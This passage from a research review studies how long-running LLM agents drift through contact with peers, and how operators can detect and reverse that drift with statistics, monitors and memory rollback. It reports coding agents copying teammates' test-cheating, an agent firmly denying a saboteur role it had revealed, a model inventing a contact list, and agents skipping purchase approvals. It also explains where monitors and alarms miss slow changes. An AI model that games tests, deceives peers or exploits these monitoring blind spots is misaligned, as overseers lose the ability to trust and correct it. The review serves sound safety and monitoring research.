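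The early failure seems to come mainly from the persona instructions. When Atif and colleagues removed details such as age, religion and occupation and kept only the assigned values, the share of faithful personas rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, though this test used only 82 personas. Telling a persona to be persuasive multiplied its odds of being unfaithful by three to five. However, the first measurement already included a partner, so some personas may have had their assigned values at first and lost them within minutes.

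The last column of the table is easy to misread as drift. Only 10.3% of the personas were assigned both traditional and survival values, but for Gemma the share ended up at 39.2%. The researchers describe such shifts as a result of repeated interaction. But they compare each persona's final values with its assigned values, and that difference has two parts:

final − assigned = (expressed at the start − assigned) + (final − expressed at the start)

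The first part is the failure to adopt the persona, and only the second is drift. Gemma's traditional-and-survival group grew by 28.9 percentage points. Only 6.4% of the personas drifted, so if the two analyses sort personas in the same way, drift can account for at most 6.4 of those points, and the other 22.5 or more were there from the start. A researcher who measured only the final population would wrongly conclude that conversation had radicalized the society, when it had hardly changed.

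The drift figures are probably too low, though, because each persona's baseline conversations are also counted in the whole history they are compared with. If a persona had six conversations, moved one step along the judge's scale after the second, and stayed there, its average shift would be only two-thirds of a step, which the judge might not register. The judge's ratings also agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

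Agents outside the laboratory also depart from their personas early. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote while people can only watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected a month of activity by about 148,000 Moltbook agents and compared what agents wrote with their own profiles. On an agent's first day, the average similarity was 0.509, barely above the 0.491 typical between a profile and another agent's writing. By day 7, the running average had fallen to 0.476. That decline may be gradual drift, but agents' writing bore little resemblance to their profiles from the start.

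### Influence or shared surroundings?

Agents on the same network see the same news, follow the same trends and often run on the same models, so they can change together without influencing one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tried to separate this kind of shared change from influence between agents on Moltbook. It defines socialization as a change in an agent's behavior caused by sustained interaction, excluding drift that would have happened anyway and the effects of outside events. The data cover about 290,000 posts by 39,000 agents from the platform's first days, up to February 8, 2026.

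Researchers used an embedding model to compare the meaning of each agent's posts in the first and second halves of its history. Most agents changed only modestly and in unrelated directions, and they were as likely to move away from the platform's average post as toward it. The most active agents changed least, but this may be a statistical effect, because an average over hundreds of posts varies less than an average over ten.

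The researchers also tested whether agents responded to votes. They took ten posts by one agent and checked whether its next ten were closer to the best-rated posts than to the worst-rated ones. They then repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled among the posts, to see what the result would be if votes made no difference. The real and shuffled results were nearly identical.

To test for influence from peers, they used the moments when an agent commented on another agent's post:

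influence = (similarity of the agent's next 20 posts to that post) − (similarity of its previous 20 posts to it)

A positive number could mean that the peer had influenced the agent, or that agents across the platform had started writing about the peer's subject that week. To separate these, the researchers repeated the calculation with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. A platform-wide change of subject should raise both numbers, while the peer's influence should raise only the first. Both centered on zero, so commenting on a post had no detectable effect on what an agent wrote later.

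Li and colleagues conclude that Moltbook shows no robust socialization. Their method detects changes of subject better than changes in values. If the purchasing agent wrote "we always wait for approval" one week and "we rarely wait for approval" the next, the software would probably rate the two posts as similar. The test also misses influence from posts that an agent read without commenting, and the data cover less than two weeks.

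Feng and colleagues studied a longer period and partly disagree. They found that 69% of the larger communities had at least one clear, recurring style of post, which they interpret as a norm. Agents also defended such norms. On February 9, the day after the other study's data end, agents published more than 350,000 near-identical posts for creating a digital token, 96% of all posts that day. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, about a third of the posts discussing the flood were complaints, including some in communities the flood had not reached.

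They also found that agents posted more after their most popular post, and that these later posts matched their profiles less well. They see this as a sign that rewards cause drift. But the match was declining over time anyway, so posts after almost any date would match less well than those before it. The earlier study used shuffled votes to guard against this problem and found no effect.

The studies disagree mostly because they counted different things. Agents in one community can write alike because they influence one another, or because similar agents joined it for the same reason. About 86% of the agents took part in only one community, so researchers had few chances to see whether an agent that moved to a new community adopted its style. Later conflict was also more likely in discussions that had conflict early on, but some subjects provoke arguments whoever speaks first.

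Even a strong tendency for toxic agents to connect with each other would also not prove that toxicity spreads between them, because toxic agents might seek each other out. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) measured this tendency on Chirper.ai, another network for AI agents, and found it was weaker than among people on human networks.

Ng and colleagues, whose agents could rewrite their own identity files, will face the same difficulty. They list the spread of such changes through social contact as a hypothesis but have not yet tested it. They plan to check whether similar changes follow the paths along which agents interacted. Only eight of the 75 agent histories in their threshold experiment contained any revision, so very little could have spread.

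Similar revisions by themselves would also be weak evidence that the agents influenced each other. They ran on the same model, lived in the same desert and answered the same prompt about whether they had changed, so two of them could each write a rule against self-deception without ever meeting. A better test would run the same world with and without communication between agents, and check whether they became more alike only when they could talk.

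Deaths complicate these results as well. Ng and colleagues also varied how fast the agents used up water, expecting scarcity to weaken their moral rules. In the one set of runs they report in detail, nine of the 25 agents changed their rules when water use was lowest, and four did at each of the two higher levels. The lower counts may partly reflect deaths, since dead agents can't revise their rules. Three agents survived at the lowest level of water use and none at the higher levels. One character, a water trader named Hale, died before its first reflection in six of nine runs and rewrote its identity five times in another.

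### Changes that lead back to a peer

The AI Village is even less controlled, but some of its records show which agent started a change. AI Digest, a research group, gives agents from several companies their own computers, a group chat and a shared goal such as raising money for charity. The project began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours a day. After every 40 actions, each agent decides what to add to its memory file, which it summarizes when the file gets too long.

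When the agents competed at computer games, some announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. In *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, Carrigan (2026) quotes the project's own report that in reruns without shared information, agents stayed with the first game they had landed on. This is good evidence of influence from ordinary peers, since nobody had planted an example. But the influence was helpful, and the agents may simply have been acting on useful information about which games they could win.

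The same report describes a harmful case in which OpenAI's o3 model imagined that the team had a list of 93 contacts for an event. Every other agent came to believe the list existed, and the team lost more than eight hours as a result. The false belief started with o3, so shared surroundings can't explain why all the agents held it.

In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes other cases she observed in the project. Once one agent announces that it is finishing for the day, others start wrapping up too. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed its role in the chat, and Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet denied it so firmly that other agents doubted the evidence, even after one of them produced the logs. Opus 4.5 then apologized for spreading unverified information, although it had been right.

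An agent's memory can make concessions like these last. In the same game, the agents voted out a teammate that had stopped working properly. An administrator told them the next day that the fault had been a real technical problem. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the teammate had been "falsely claiming platform issues." That agent would read the group's mistake as fact in later sessions.

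Kozobarich describes the Village as a field site, not a controlled experiment. Observers naturally remember the day a false belief spread and forget the many days when agents ignored one another. Her cases therefore show that peers can change an agent's beliefs and plans during ordinary work, but not how often they do.

### Why contagion looks weaker in long runs

Nothing in the long-running populations comes close to the contagion in Vaid's coding teams. Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose that, as in those teams, an agent breaks a rule 94% of the time with a relevant example in view and 4% of the time otherwise. Its overall rate depends on how often it has such an example:

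| Share of decisions with a relevant example in view | Overall rate of rule-breaking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 49% |

Experimenters show an agent an example just before the decision it bears on. On Moltbook, an agent that reads about philosophy in the morning may post about software in the afternoon. Agents there also seldom converse. Only 2.9% of commenting relationships were mutual, and only 0.5% of exchanges reached a reply to a reply. Contagion could therefore be very strong in the rare moments when an example is relevant, yet hardly affect an average over thousands of posts.

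Another reason is that the coding teams could not pass their faulty tests without cheating, whereas agents in the simulated town could earn credits without stealing. The town agents' prompt also included an instruction not to simply follow others, which may have directly reduced conformity.

Peers in a large population also set conflicting examples. An agent in the mixed town could watch Flora burn a library and the Claude agents publish research on the same day. In many laboratory studies, by contrast, every peer gives the same wrong answer. Agents resist that answer much better when even half of their peers are right.

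Some of the gap probably comes from measurement. Software can check whether a program cheats, but similarity between posts and a judge's five-point scale are coarse measures that could miss a slow change in how an agent treats a rule. Comparing late behavior with early behavior also misses any change during the first exchanges, when peers had most of their effect in the debates.

None of these reasons is specific to long runs, so running for a long time doesn't by itself make an agent safe. Like the coding agents, the purchasing agent reads about the kind of task it then performs. Every morning it reads about urgent orders and then decides how to handle urgent orders. Its company could test whether this matters by keeping the folder the same length and varying only how many notes mention a skipped approval. If one such note a month has no effect but one a day does, the strong laboratory results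 and the weak Moltbook results could both be right.

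## How can an operator detect slow drift?

Besides experimenting with the notes in the folder, the company has to detect drift in the agent it is running. If the agent skips one more approval in every hundred each week, nobody will see the change day to day. To detect it, the company needs a fixed baseline and enough tests to tell a small change from chance.

### A test that does not disturb the agent

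The company should record the agent's baseline behavior before the agent interacts with other agents. It could write 100 test orders above $1,000, some of them urgent, give them to a fresh copy of the agent and store the results. It should also log the model version, system prompt and sampling settings, along with every later change to them, as *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends. Otherwise it could mistake a provider's update for drift.

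The agent's first days of deployment are a poor substitute for this baseline, because its behavior may already be changing. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models track changing records, such as warehouse stock, through 100-turn conversations. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, and it collapsed even when the questions never got harder. A baseline taken from the first few dozen turns would have included the collapse.

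Once the agent is at work, the company can give the test orders to a copy of it and then discard the copy, as Ding and colleagues did with coding sessions. If the agent has tools, the copy needs the agent's context, its own duplicates of the memory folder and the shared folder, and a simulated ordering system. Otherwise, the copy could order real printer paper or leave a note that the real agent reads the next morning.

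The tests should run on a fixed schedule, such as every Monday at 9 a.m. If the agent decides when to be checked, it will ask when it is in doubt, and drift can remove that doubt. For example, an agent that has come to treat late approval as normal has no reason to report it. A schedule also stops the company from testing only after complaints, which would make the agent look worse than it usually is.

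A fall in approvals could still have several causes, which control arms help to separate.

| Control arm | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A fresh agent tested on the same day | A change in the model, the tools or the test itself |
| An agent that did the same work without peers | The effect of the agent's own work and mistakes |
| An agent that read ordinary work text of the same length instead of peers' notes | The effect of a longer context |

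Another of Şenol's experiments shows why context length needs its own control. Models received 48 math problems piece by piece, with either their own earlier replies kept in the context or only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% with its replies and 90% without them. But removing the replies also shortened the context, so the experiment cannot show whether the replies' content or their length lowered the score.

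### What each signal can catch

The company also has to decide what to measure in these tests and in the agent's daily work.

| Signal | What it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules checked by code | Breaches that leave a record, such as an order without approval | Almost nothing per check, once someone has written the rule |
| Logs of tool use | New working habits, including those that break no rule | Little, if the logs are complete |
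| Answers scored by a judge model | Changes in tone, stated views and reasons | A model call per answer, plus human labels to check the judge |
| Distance between text embeddings | Changes in subject and wording | Very little |
| Readings of internal activations | Changes that may not yet show in the text | Little computing, but access to the model's internals |
| Group measures | Agents losing their independence | Little, but records from every agent |

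Code is the most dependable way to count breaches that leave a record. In the mixed world of *Emergence World*, the log of successful tool calls contained 237 violations. A language model that classified every action marked 600 as violations of some kind, partly because it also counted failed attempts and memory entries about crimes. But code checks only the rules someone thought to write, so a rule about orders above $1,000 would miss an agent that splits a $1,500 order in two.

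Simple rules can also react too late. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared several monitors on records of agents' actions. Keyword rules caught 45% of violations, because they could respond only when the agent was already using a dangerous tool. A judge model caught 53% but also flagged 38% of the safe runs. The best monitor used the agent's current state to estimate the chance of a violation in the next few steps. It caught 95% and flagged 12% of the safe runs. These violations happened within single tasks, so the result may not carry over to drift that takes weeks.

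Tool logs can reveal a change before an agent breaks any rule. *DriftGuard* (2026) checks whether an agent has changed which tools it uses, the inputs it gives them or the order of its steps. It assesses harm separately, because a changed action may be harmless or even an improvement. Logs can fail when the tools change. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that counts calls only to tools that appeared in its training data. If an agent uses only new tools, every count is zero, so the detector has no information about what the agent did.

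An operator can compute embedding distances, such as the one Luo and Laban used to measure persona drift, without access to the model. These distances measure how much the text has changed but not whether the change matters, and they can miss a reversal of meaning. They also have not been validated on agents that have changed over weeks. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tested its own detector of this kind on 100 prompts that the developers had written by hand.

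Comparing an agent's answers with one another can make a worsening agent appear to improve. In Şenol's long conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity between its repeated explanations rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

An operator can measure persona more directly from the model's activations. A persona vector is a direction like the Assistant Axis, but for a single trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measured how far each response lay along such a vector and recorded the model's choices separately. An operator should record both too, because the purchasing agent could skip approvals while its activation readings stay normal, since ordinary work barely moved models along the Assistant Axis.

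*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard method could not extract persona vectors for some traits, and it leaves open whether vectors carry over from one model to another. Long-running agents have long contexts, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing activation monitors performed poorly when moved from short contexts to long ones, though new designs helped.

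A monitor can also score well in research and still be useless as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether a monitor could use an agent's activations to predict that the agent was about to obey instructions hidden in a tool result. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. A few safe cases with very high scores can push the threshold above nearly all other cases. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with observable information caught 64% and 72% of unsafe cases at the same 5% setting.

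Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should base monitoring on observable records and treat internal readings as an optional refinement. This approach suits most companies, which rent their models and cannot see the activations.

Group measures can show that agents have stopped checking one another. A team that used to disagree about one order in five and now never does may have lost its independence, or it may have learned the right answer. In *Emergence World*, agents in the Claude world cast 98% of their votes in favor of proposals. The researchers count anything above 85% as rubber-stamping, but this was also the only world without a recorded crime. To tell these cases apart, the company could have each agent assess the same orders separately. If their answers still vary as much as they did at baseline, the agents are giving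 way in discussion and their own judgment has not drifted.

Because these signals fail in different ways, agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one alone. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend looking for such agreement and comparing results with suitable baselines. For the purchasing agent, the code check on approvals should be the main alarm, and the other signals can help explain why it went off.

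### When the judge is wrong

Judge models can assess things that code cannot, such as whether an agent is lying, but their errors can look like drift. In *Emergence World*, a Gemini model read every logged action and flagged possible deceptions, which the researchers then checked. Of the 28 flags in the mixed world, they confirmed 12, found 7 to be false and could not verify 9, so between 43% and 75% of the flags were correct.

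Some of the false flags were truthful complaints about thefts and fires, which the judge mistook for fabrications. This kind of error can create a false trend. If one agent starts burning buildings, its victims complain more, and the judge reports more lying even though no agent has become less honest.

The number of flags also depended on technical details. One false claim sent to five agents produced five flags. When a call to the judge failed, the software recorded a batch of 50 actions as clean. A change in the number of flags could therefore come from how widely agents broadcast messages or from an unreliable connection.

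An operator can correct for steady errors by measuring them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with a sample that people have labeled as well. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of clean actions it passes. The share it flags overall is then

flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

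Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the true violation rate is 4%. It flags 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96, or 8.4% of actions, and more than half of those flags are false. Solving the equation for the true rate recovers the 4%:

true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the agent picks up its peers' hurried tone, and the judge now wrongly flags 9% of clean actions instead of 5%. It then flags 12.2% of all actions, and the old correction turns this into a violation rate of 8.5%. The company would conclude that violations had doubled, even though only the agent's style had changed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about using one calibration for all the conditions being compared. The company needs human labels from the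 later weeks too.

Human labels are expensive. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), trusted labels cost about 16 times as much as judge scores. But skipping them can make the results badly wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when judges were substantially biased, the uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value, while the corrected ones contained it about 90% of the time.

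### How many trials it takes

Even with perfect measurement, small changes take many trials to detect. Suppose the company wants to notice a rise in skipped approvals from 4% to 8%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of trials needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

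Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. For a rise from 4% to 8%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) / 0.0016, or about 550 trials per arm. Detecting a rise from 4% to 20% would take only about 60 per arm.

An agent that places ten large orders a day would need 55 days to produce 550 trials, and it could drift further in that time. The company could run all 550 in one morning on copies of the agent. Those trials would accurately show how the agent behaves now. But the copies all share one history, so the company would need several independent runs to learn whether the agent's peers caused the change or whether another agent would drift the same way.

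Trials within a run also tend to have similar results, so the company needs more of them. If each run tests ten orders, and results within a run have a correlation of 0.1, the company needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many orders, or about 1,050 per arm.

Şenol calculated that if a model starts at 80% accuracy and the monitor averages 20 turns from a single conversation, the smallest drop it can reliably detect is 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations lowers this to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. In simulations of real detectors, a single conversation was enough only for drops of about 50 points.

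Pooling works best when the agents drift together. If one of 18 purchasing agents starts skipping 22% of approvals and the others stay at 4%, the average rises by only one percentage point, so the company should also keep a separate record for each agent.

Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. Gao notes that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in 10 independent checks and a 64% chance in 20. A company that tests every week and reacts to the first significant result will probably conclude within months that its agent has drifted, even if it hasn't.

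Choosing a stricter threshold also takes data. Gao shows that an operator needs at least 59 independent clean cases to be 95% confident that an alarm's false-alarm rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 59 cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With only 23 clean cases on one benchmark, Gao's procedure set no threshold.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for repeated checks. It adds up small deviations that would each be unremarkable alone. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites later proofs that it is optimal under certain conditions. In the form that *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses, the running total is

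S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + Z(t))

Z(t) is the evidence of a change at time t. The alarm goes off when the total, S, reaches a set limit. S cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot offset a later run of bad ones.

Suppose the company runs 100 test orders a week, and the agent normally skips approval on 4. An ordinary weekly alarm might go off at 10, which is about three standard deviations above normal. For the chart, the company can use the week's count minus 5 as the evidence and set the limit at 8. The 5 is halfway between the normal 4 and a rise to 6. Without drift, each alarm would go off about once every three years.

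| Week | Skipped approvals per 100 | Chart with fixed baseline | Chart with updated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 (alarm) | 1.75 |
| 8 | 6 | 10 (alarm) | 0 |

In these invented figures, no week's value comes near ten, so the weekly alarm does not go off. The chart with the fixed baseline triggers an alarm in week 7.

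The last column shows what happens if the company keeps updating its baseline to the average of the previous four weeks. By week 8 the baseline has risen from 4 to 7. The chart returns to zero because the company is now comparing a drifted agent with the agent's earlier drifted behavior.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports the same weakness in a simulation of five agents that exchanged answers to questions, some of which had answers that changed over time. With a fixed baseline, the agents' legitimate learning caused repeated false alarms. Updating the baseline from the last 200 steps avoided these alarms. But the updated chart largely missed a planted agent that gradually replaced its answers with a fixed phrase over 800 steps, although it caught one that made the change in ten steps. The paper also proves that a sudden, lasting shift raises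 such a chart's chance of an alarm only until its baseline window has filled with new behavior. This applies to CUSUM as well.

A monitor probably cannot both accept all legitimate learning and catch every slow change. For a purchasing agent, a workable compromise is to keep the original baseline and replace it only when management changes a rule. The new baseline should come from a fresh agent running under the new rule, not from the agent already at work. This will cause some false alarms when the agent has learned something useful on the job, and a person will have to review them.

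### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into one number, the Agent Stability Index. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The measures fall into four groups of three, and the index is a weighted sum of the group averages.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, similarity of reasoning, match between confidence and accuracy |
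| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, order of calls, settings |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages needed to hand over a task, keeping to roles |
| Behavioral boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs, new kinds of error, human interventions |

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The software computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Elsewhere the paper uses cutoffs of 0.85 for the first detectable drift and 0.70 for systems that have clearly drifted.

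The best-known figure in Rath's paper, that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, comes from a simulation of 847 workflows, not from observing agents. Rath modeled the workflows on the characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models and generated the labels for correct answers. The projected fall in task success from 87% to 51% comes from the same simulation. Both figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence about when, or whether, real agents drift. They are easy to mistake for observations of real agents because the paper's discussion of its limitations mentions financial services data and 18-month observation windows.

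The index could still serve as a checklist of things to log, but it has serious weaknesses as an alarm. Averaging hides concentrated failures. If the purchasing agent stopped asking for approval, its scores for choice of tools and order of calls might both drop to zero. With everything else unchanged, the index would be 0.83, well above the alarm level. If the rest stayed perfect, at least three of the 12 measures would have to reach zero to set off the alarm.

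The index also takes its baseline from the first 20 interactions, so it would miss an early shift if the peers were present from the start. Because it counts agreement between agents as stability, a team whose members had all copied the habit of skipping approvals could score higher than a team that still argued about it.

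## What resets a drifted agent, and what does not?

After the alarm goes off, the company has to get its purchasing agent to ask for approval again. It could remind the agent of the rule, shorten its context, start a new copy from the old one's notes, or restore an earlier version of its memory. These remedies differ in how much useful knowledge they discard, so it makes sense to try the ones that discard the least first.

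### Reminders and clearer instructions

A reminder leaves the agent's existing context in place. Ding and colleagues tested a reminder of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor, on models whose manner had become more personal during long coding sessions. The anchor consists of two short scripted exchanges, inserted once. One reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. The other shows it how to answer a request with only a single command.

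To test whether the anchor's content mattered, they also inserted placebo exchanges in the same format but on unrelated subjects. The table shows Claude Sonnet 5's scores afterward on the 0-to-3 scale, where 3 is a fully reserved assistant.

| Text inserted after the session | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
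| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The anchor | 2.91 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and a half of the anchor's gain, so almost any short, orderly exchange seems to partly reset the model. Giving the anchor's instructions twice, before the session and again before the question, worked slightly better than the anchor (2.99).

The rest of the gain came from the anchor's wording, which says that the model has no preferences. Responses that disclaim preferences get full marks on the scale, so a high score may show that the model is following a new instruction, not that its original manner has returned. An operator may also not want an agent that denies having any preferences. In a separate comparison, the formatting example without the denial left the model's manner as drifted as before.

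The anchor's effect on manner was still near the top of the scale about 100 messages later, while the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. The anchor's effect on practical work was less durable. Sonnet 5 met strict formatting requirements, such as a table with an exact header, in 82% of cases without help, 95% right after the anchor, and 97% right after the unit-conversion placebo. A hundred messages later, the rates were 85% for the anchor and 82% for the placebo.

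Reminders also seem to work better close to the decision. Four Claude models scored 0.15 to 0.43 points lower when the reminder was in the system prompt than when it was in a recent message. Li and colleagues found that, for the much older LLaMA2, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages helped most late in a conversation, although every copy uses context. The purchasing agent's company could attach the approval rule to each large order instead of relying on the copy at the top of the context.

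Rewriting the system prompt is less dependable. In the stock-trading tests by Menon and colleagues, a more explicit prompt clearly helped only GPT-5-mini, and two models kept pursuing their old goal after the prompt changed. The researchers had edited the original prompt without adding a message about the change, so those models may not have noticed it. An operator who changes a rule during a session should probably also announce it in a new message.

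### Compaction

Compaction discards detail, so it might remove the text that caused the drift. Ding and colleagues collected 57 coding sessions, 42 of which included at least one compaction, for 169 compactions in total. They measured the drift gap before and after each one and found an average change of −0.03 (95% confidence interval: −0.074 to +0.019).

This rules out a full reset but not a partial one. Sonnet 5's average gap in these sessions was about 0.17, so a fall of 0.074 would have removed nearly half of it. The measurements also concern the model's manner, and compaction could affect rule-following differently. For the purchasing agent, much would depend on what the summary keeps. The company can reduce the risk by requiring every summary to quote the approval rule in full and record which agent did what.

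### Starting again from notes

Vaid tested how much of a bad habit survives a fresh start, which discards the whole context. Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat raised cheating on the next problem from 32% to 70% when the conversation continued, but to just 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

With 168 agents in each group, a difference of 7 points could easily be due to chance, so the fresh start removed most, and perhaps all, of the habit. But about a third of the new agents cheated even when the previous agent had seen no cheat, so restarting can undo drift but cannot fix a problem that was present at baseline.

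These agents wrote their notes after a single programming problem. The purchasing agent's memory covers three weeks and includes the line "urgent orders: approval can follow," which a new copy would read before doing anything else. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that filtering the current prompt does not repair this, because the harm is already in the stored records.

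They propose checking each record for its source, its authority to influence an action, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a policy. Here is how that could look for some invented lines from the purchasing agent's memory.

| Line in memory | Source | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The paper supplier delivers in two days | Delivery records | Keep |
| Orders above $1,000 need approval | Management | Replace with the exact rule |
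| Urgent orders: approval can follow | The agent's own conclusion | Delete |
| Other agents send urgent orders first | Peers' notes | Delete, even if true |

The last line may be accurate, but the agent could treat it as permission. A filter can also miss a habit that no single line expresses. If the memory lists 40 urgent orders and none had approval, the new agent may imitate the pattern even though nobody wrote it down as a rule.

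### Rolling memory back

Restoring an earlier version of the memory avoids having to judge each line. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory every time the agent writes to it. A pointer marks the snapshot in use. Rolling back moves the pointer to an older snapshot, and the agent can no longer read anything it stored later. An operator can choose the version by number or describe it in ordinary words, which the software matches against a short summary of each change.

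Saving the whole memory matters because one bad entry may already have influenced others. Google's Vertex AI can restore individual entries, but the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit covers only a single session. Most systems offer even less, and *Always-On Agents*, a review of 435 works, calls rollback the rarest capability.

After a rollback, agents using ChronoMem answered questions about their history more consistently with the restored version than agents that relied on prompts or retrieval alone. Those tests used facts from long conversations, so they don't show that rollback removes a habit.

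Gradual drift also makes it hard to know how far back to go. A reasonable estimate of when the drift began is the last time the total on the cumulative-sum chart described earlier was at zero. In the invented example, the alarm went off in week 7, but the total had last been at zero in week 2, so the company should restore the memory from the end of week 2. Going back only to week 6 would restore an agent that had already drifted. The company would lose five weeks of notes, though it could add back the harmless facts after checking them.

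Su and colleagues roll back the agent's memory but do not try to undo effects outside it, such as an order the agent has already placed. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent's context and its working environment to the same checkpoint. It keeps a separate record of the earlier attempts, so the agent loses less of what it learned from them. That record could also bring the habit back if it included an unapproved order that went well. Neither system can change what the agent's peers have already read in its notes.

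### Changes inside the model

Some remedies leave the text alone and change how the model processes it. Split-softmax, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, increases the share of attention that goes to the system prompt. If that share is π, the method replaces it with

new share = πᵏ

where k is a number between 0 and 1, and smaller values have a stronger effect. It then scales down the attention on all other text so that the total is still 1. If the system prompt gets 1% of the attention, setting k to 0.8 raises this to 2.5%, and setting it to 0.5 raises it to 10%.

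The tests of split-softmax used LLaMA2-70B-chat in 16-turn conversations. Making the model follow its system prompt more closely also lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When methods were compared at equal losses in MMLU score, split-softmax did as well as repeating the system prompt or better, and it used no extra context. Split-softmax worked best early in the conversation and repetition worked best later, which is the part that matters more for an agent that runs for weeks.

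Activation capping is a newer method that acts on the model's persona. Lu and colleagues used it in 2026 to keep a model from moving too far from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. At selected layers, they adjusted the activations h at every token:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activations h along it, and τ is the minimum position allowed. If the position is 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 units in the direction of the axis. If the position is 6, nothing changes.

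Capping reduced harmful responses from Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with an instruction to play a character likely to comply. It did not lower performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The layers and the minimum were chosen using these same prompts and tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller.

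A simulated user in emotional distress gradually moved Llama away from the assistant end until the model encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping also mitigated this.

The cap would probably do little for the purchasing agent, because ordinary work keeps models close to the assistant end, where the cap changes nothing. Like split-softmax, it requires access to the model's internal computations, so a company that rents its model cannot use either method unless the provider offers it.

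### Warnings, reversals and fewer peers

If peers are causing the drift, a company can also change what the agents tell one another. Vaid had an honest agent post a warning in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating. In teams with one cheating member, whose code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

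Warnings also slowed the spread of cheating in the networks of 256 agents. After three rounds, 12% of the ordinary agents cheated when the 64 planted honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. The experiment model wrote these warnings from a fixed prompt, so the results don't show how often agents would warn one another unprompted.

A warning worked much better before the record labeled a cheat "accepted." After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already labeled. In another experiment, an honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference (78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without the note). That record also contained an accepted cheat, so the note may have had little effect because of the label, the note's position or both.

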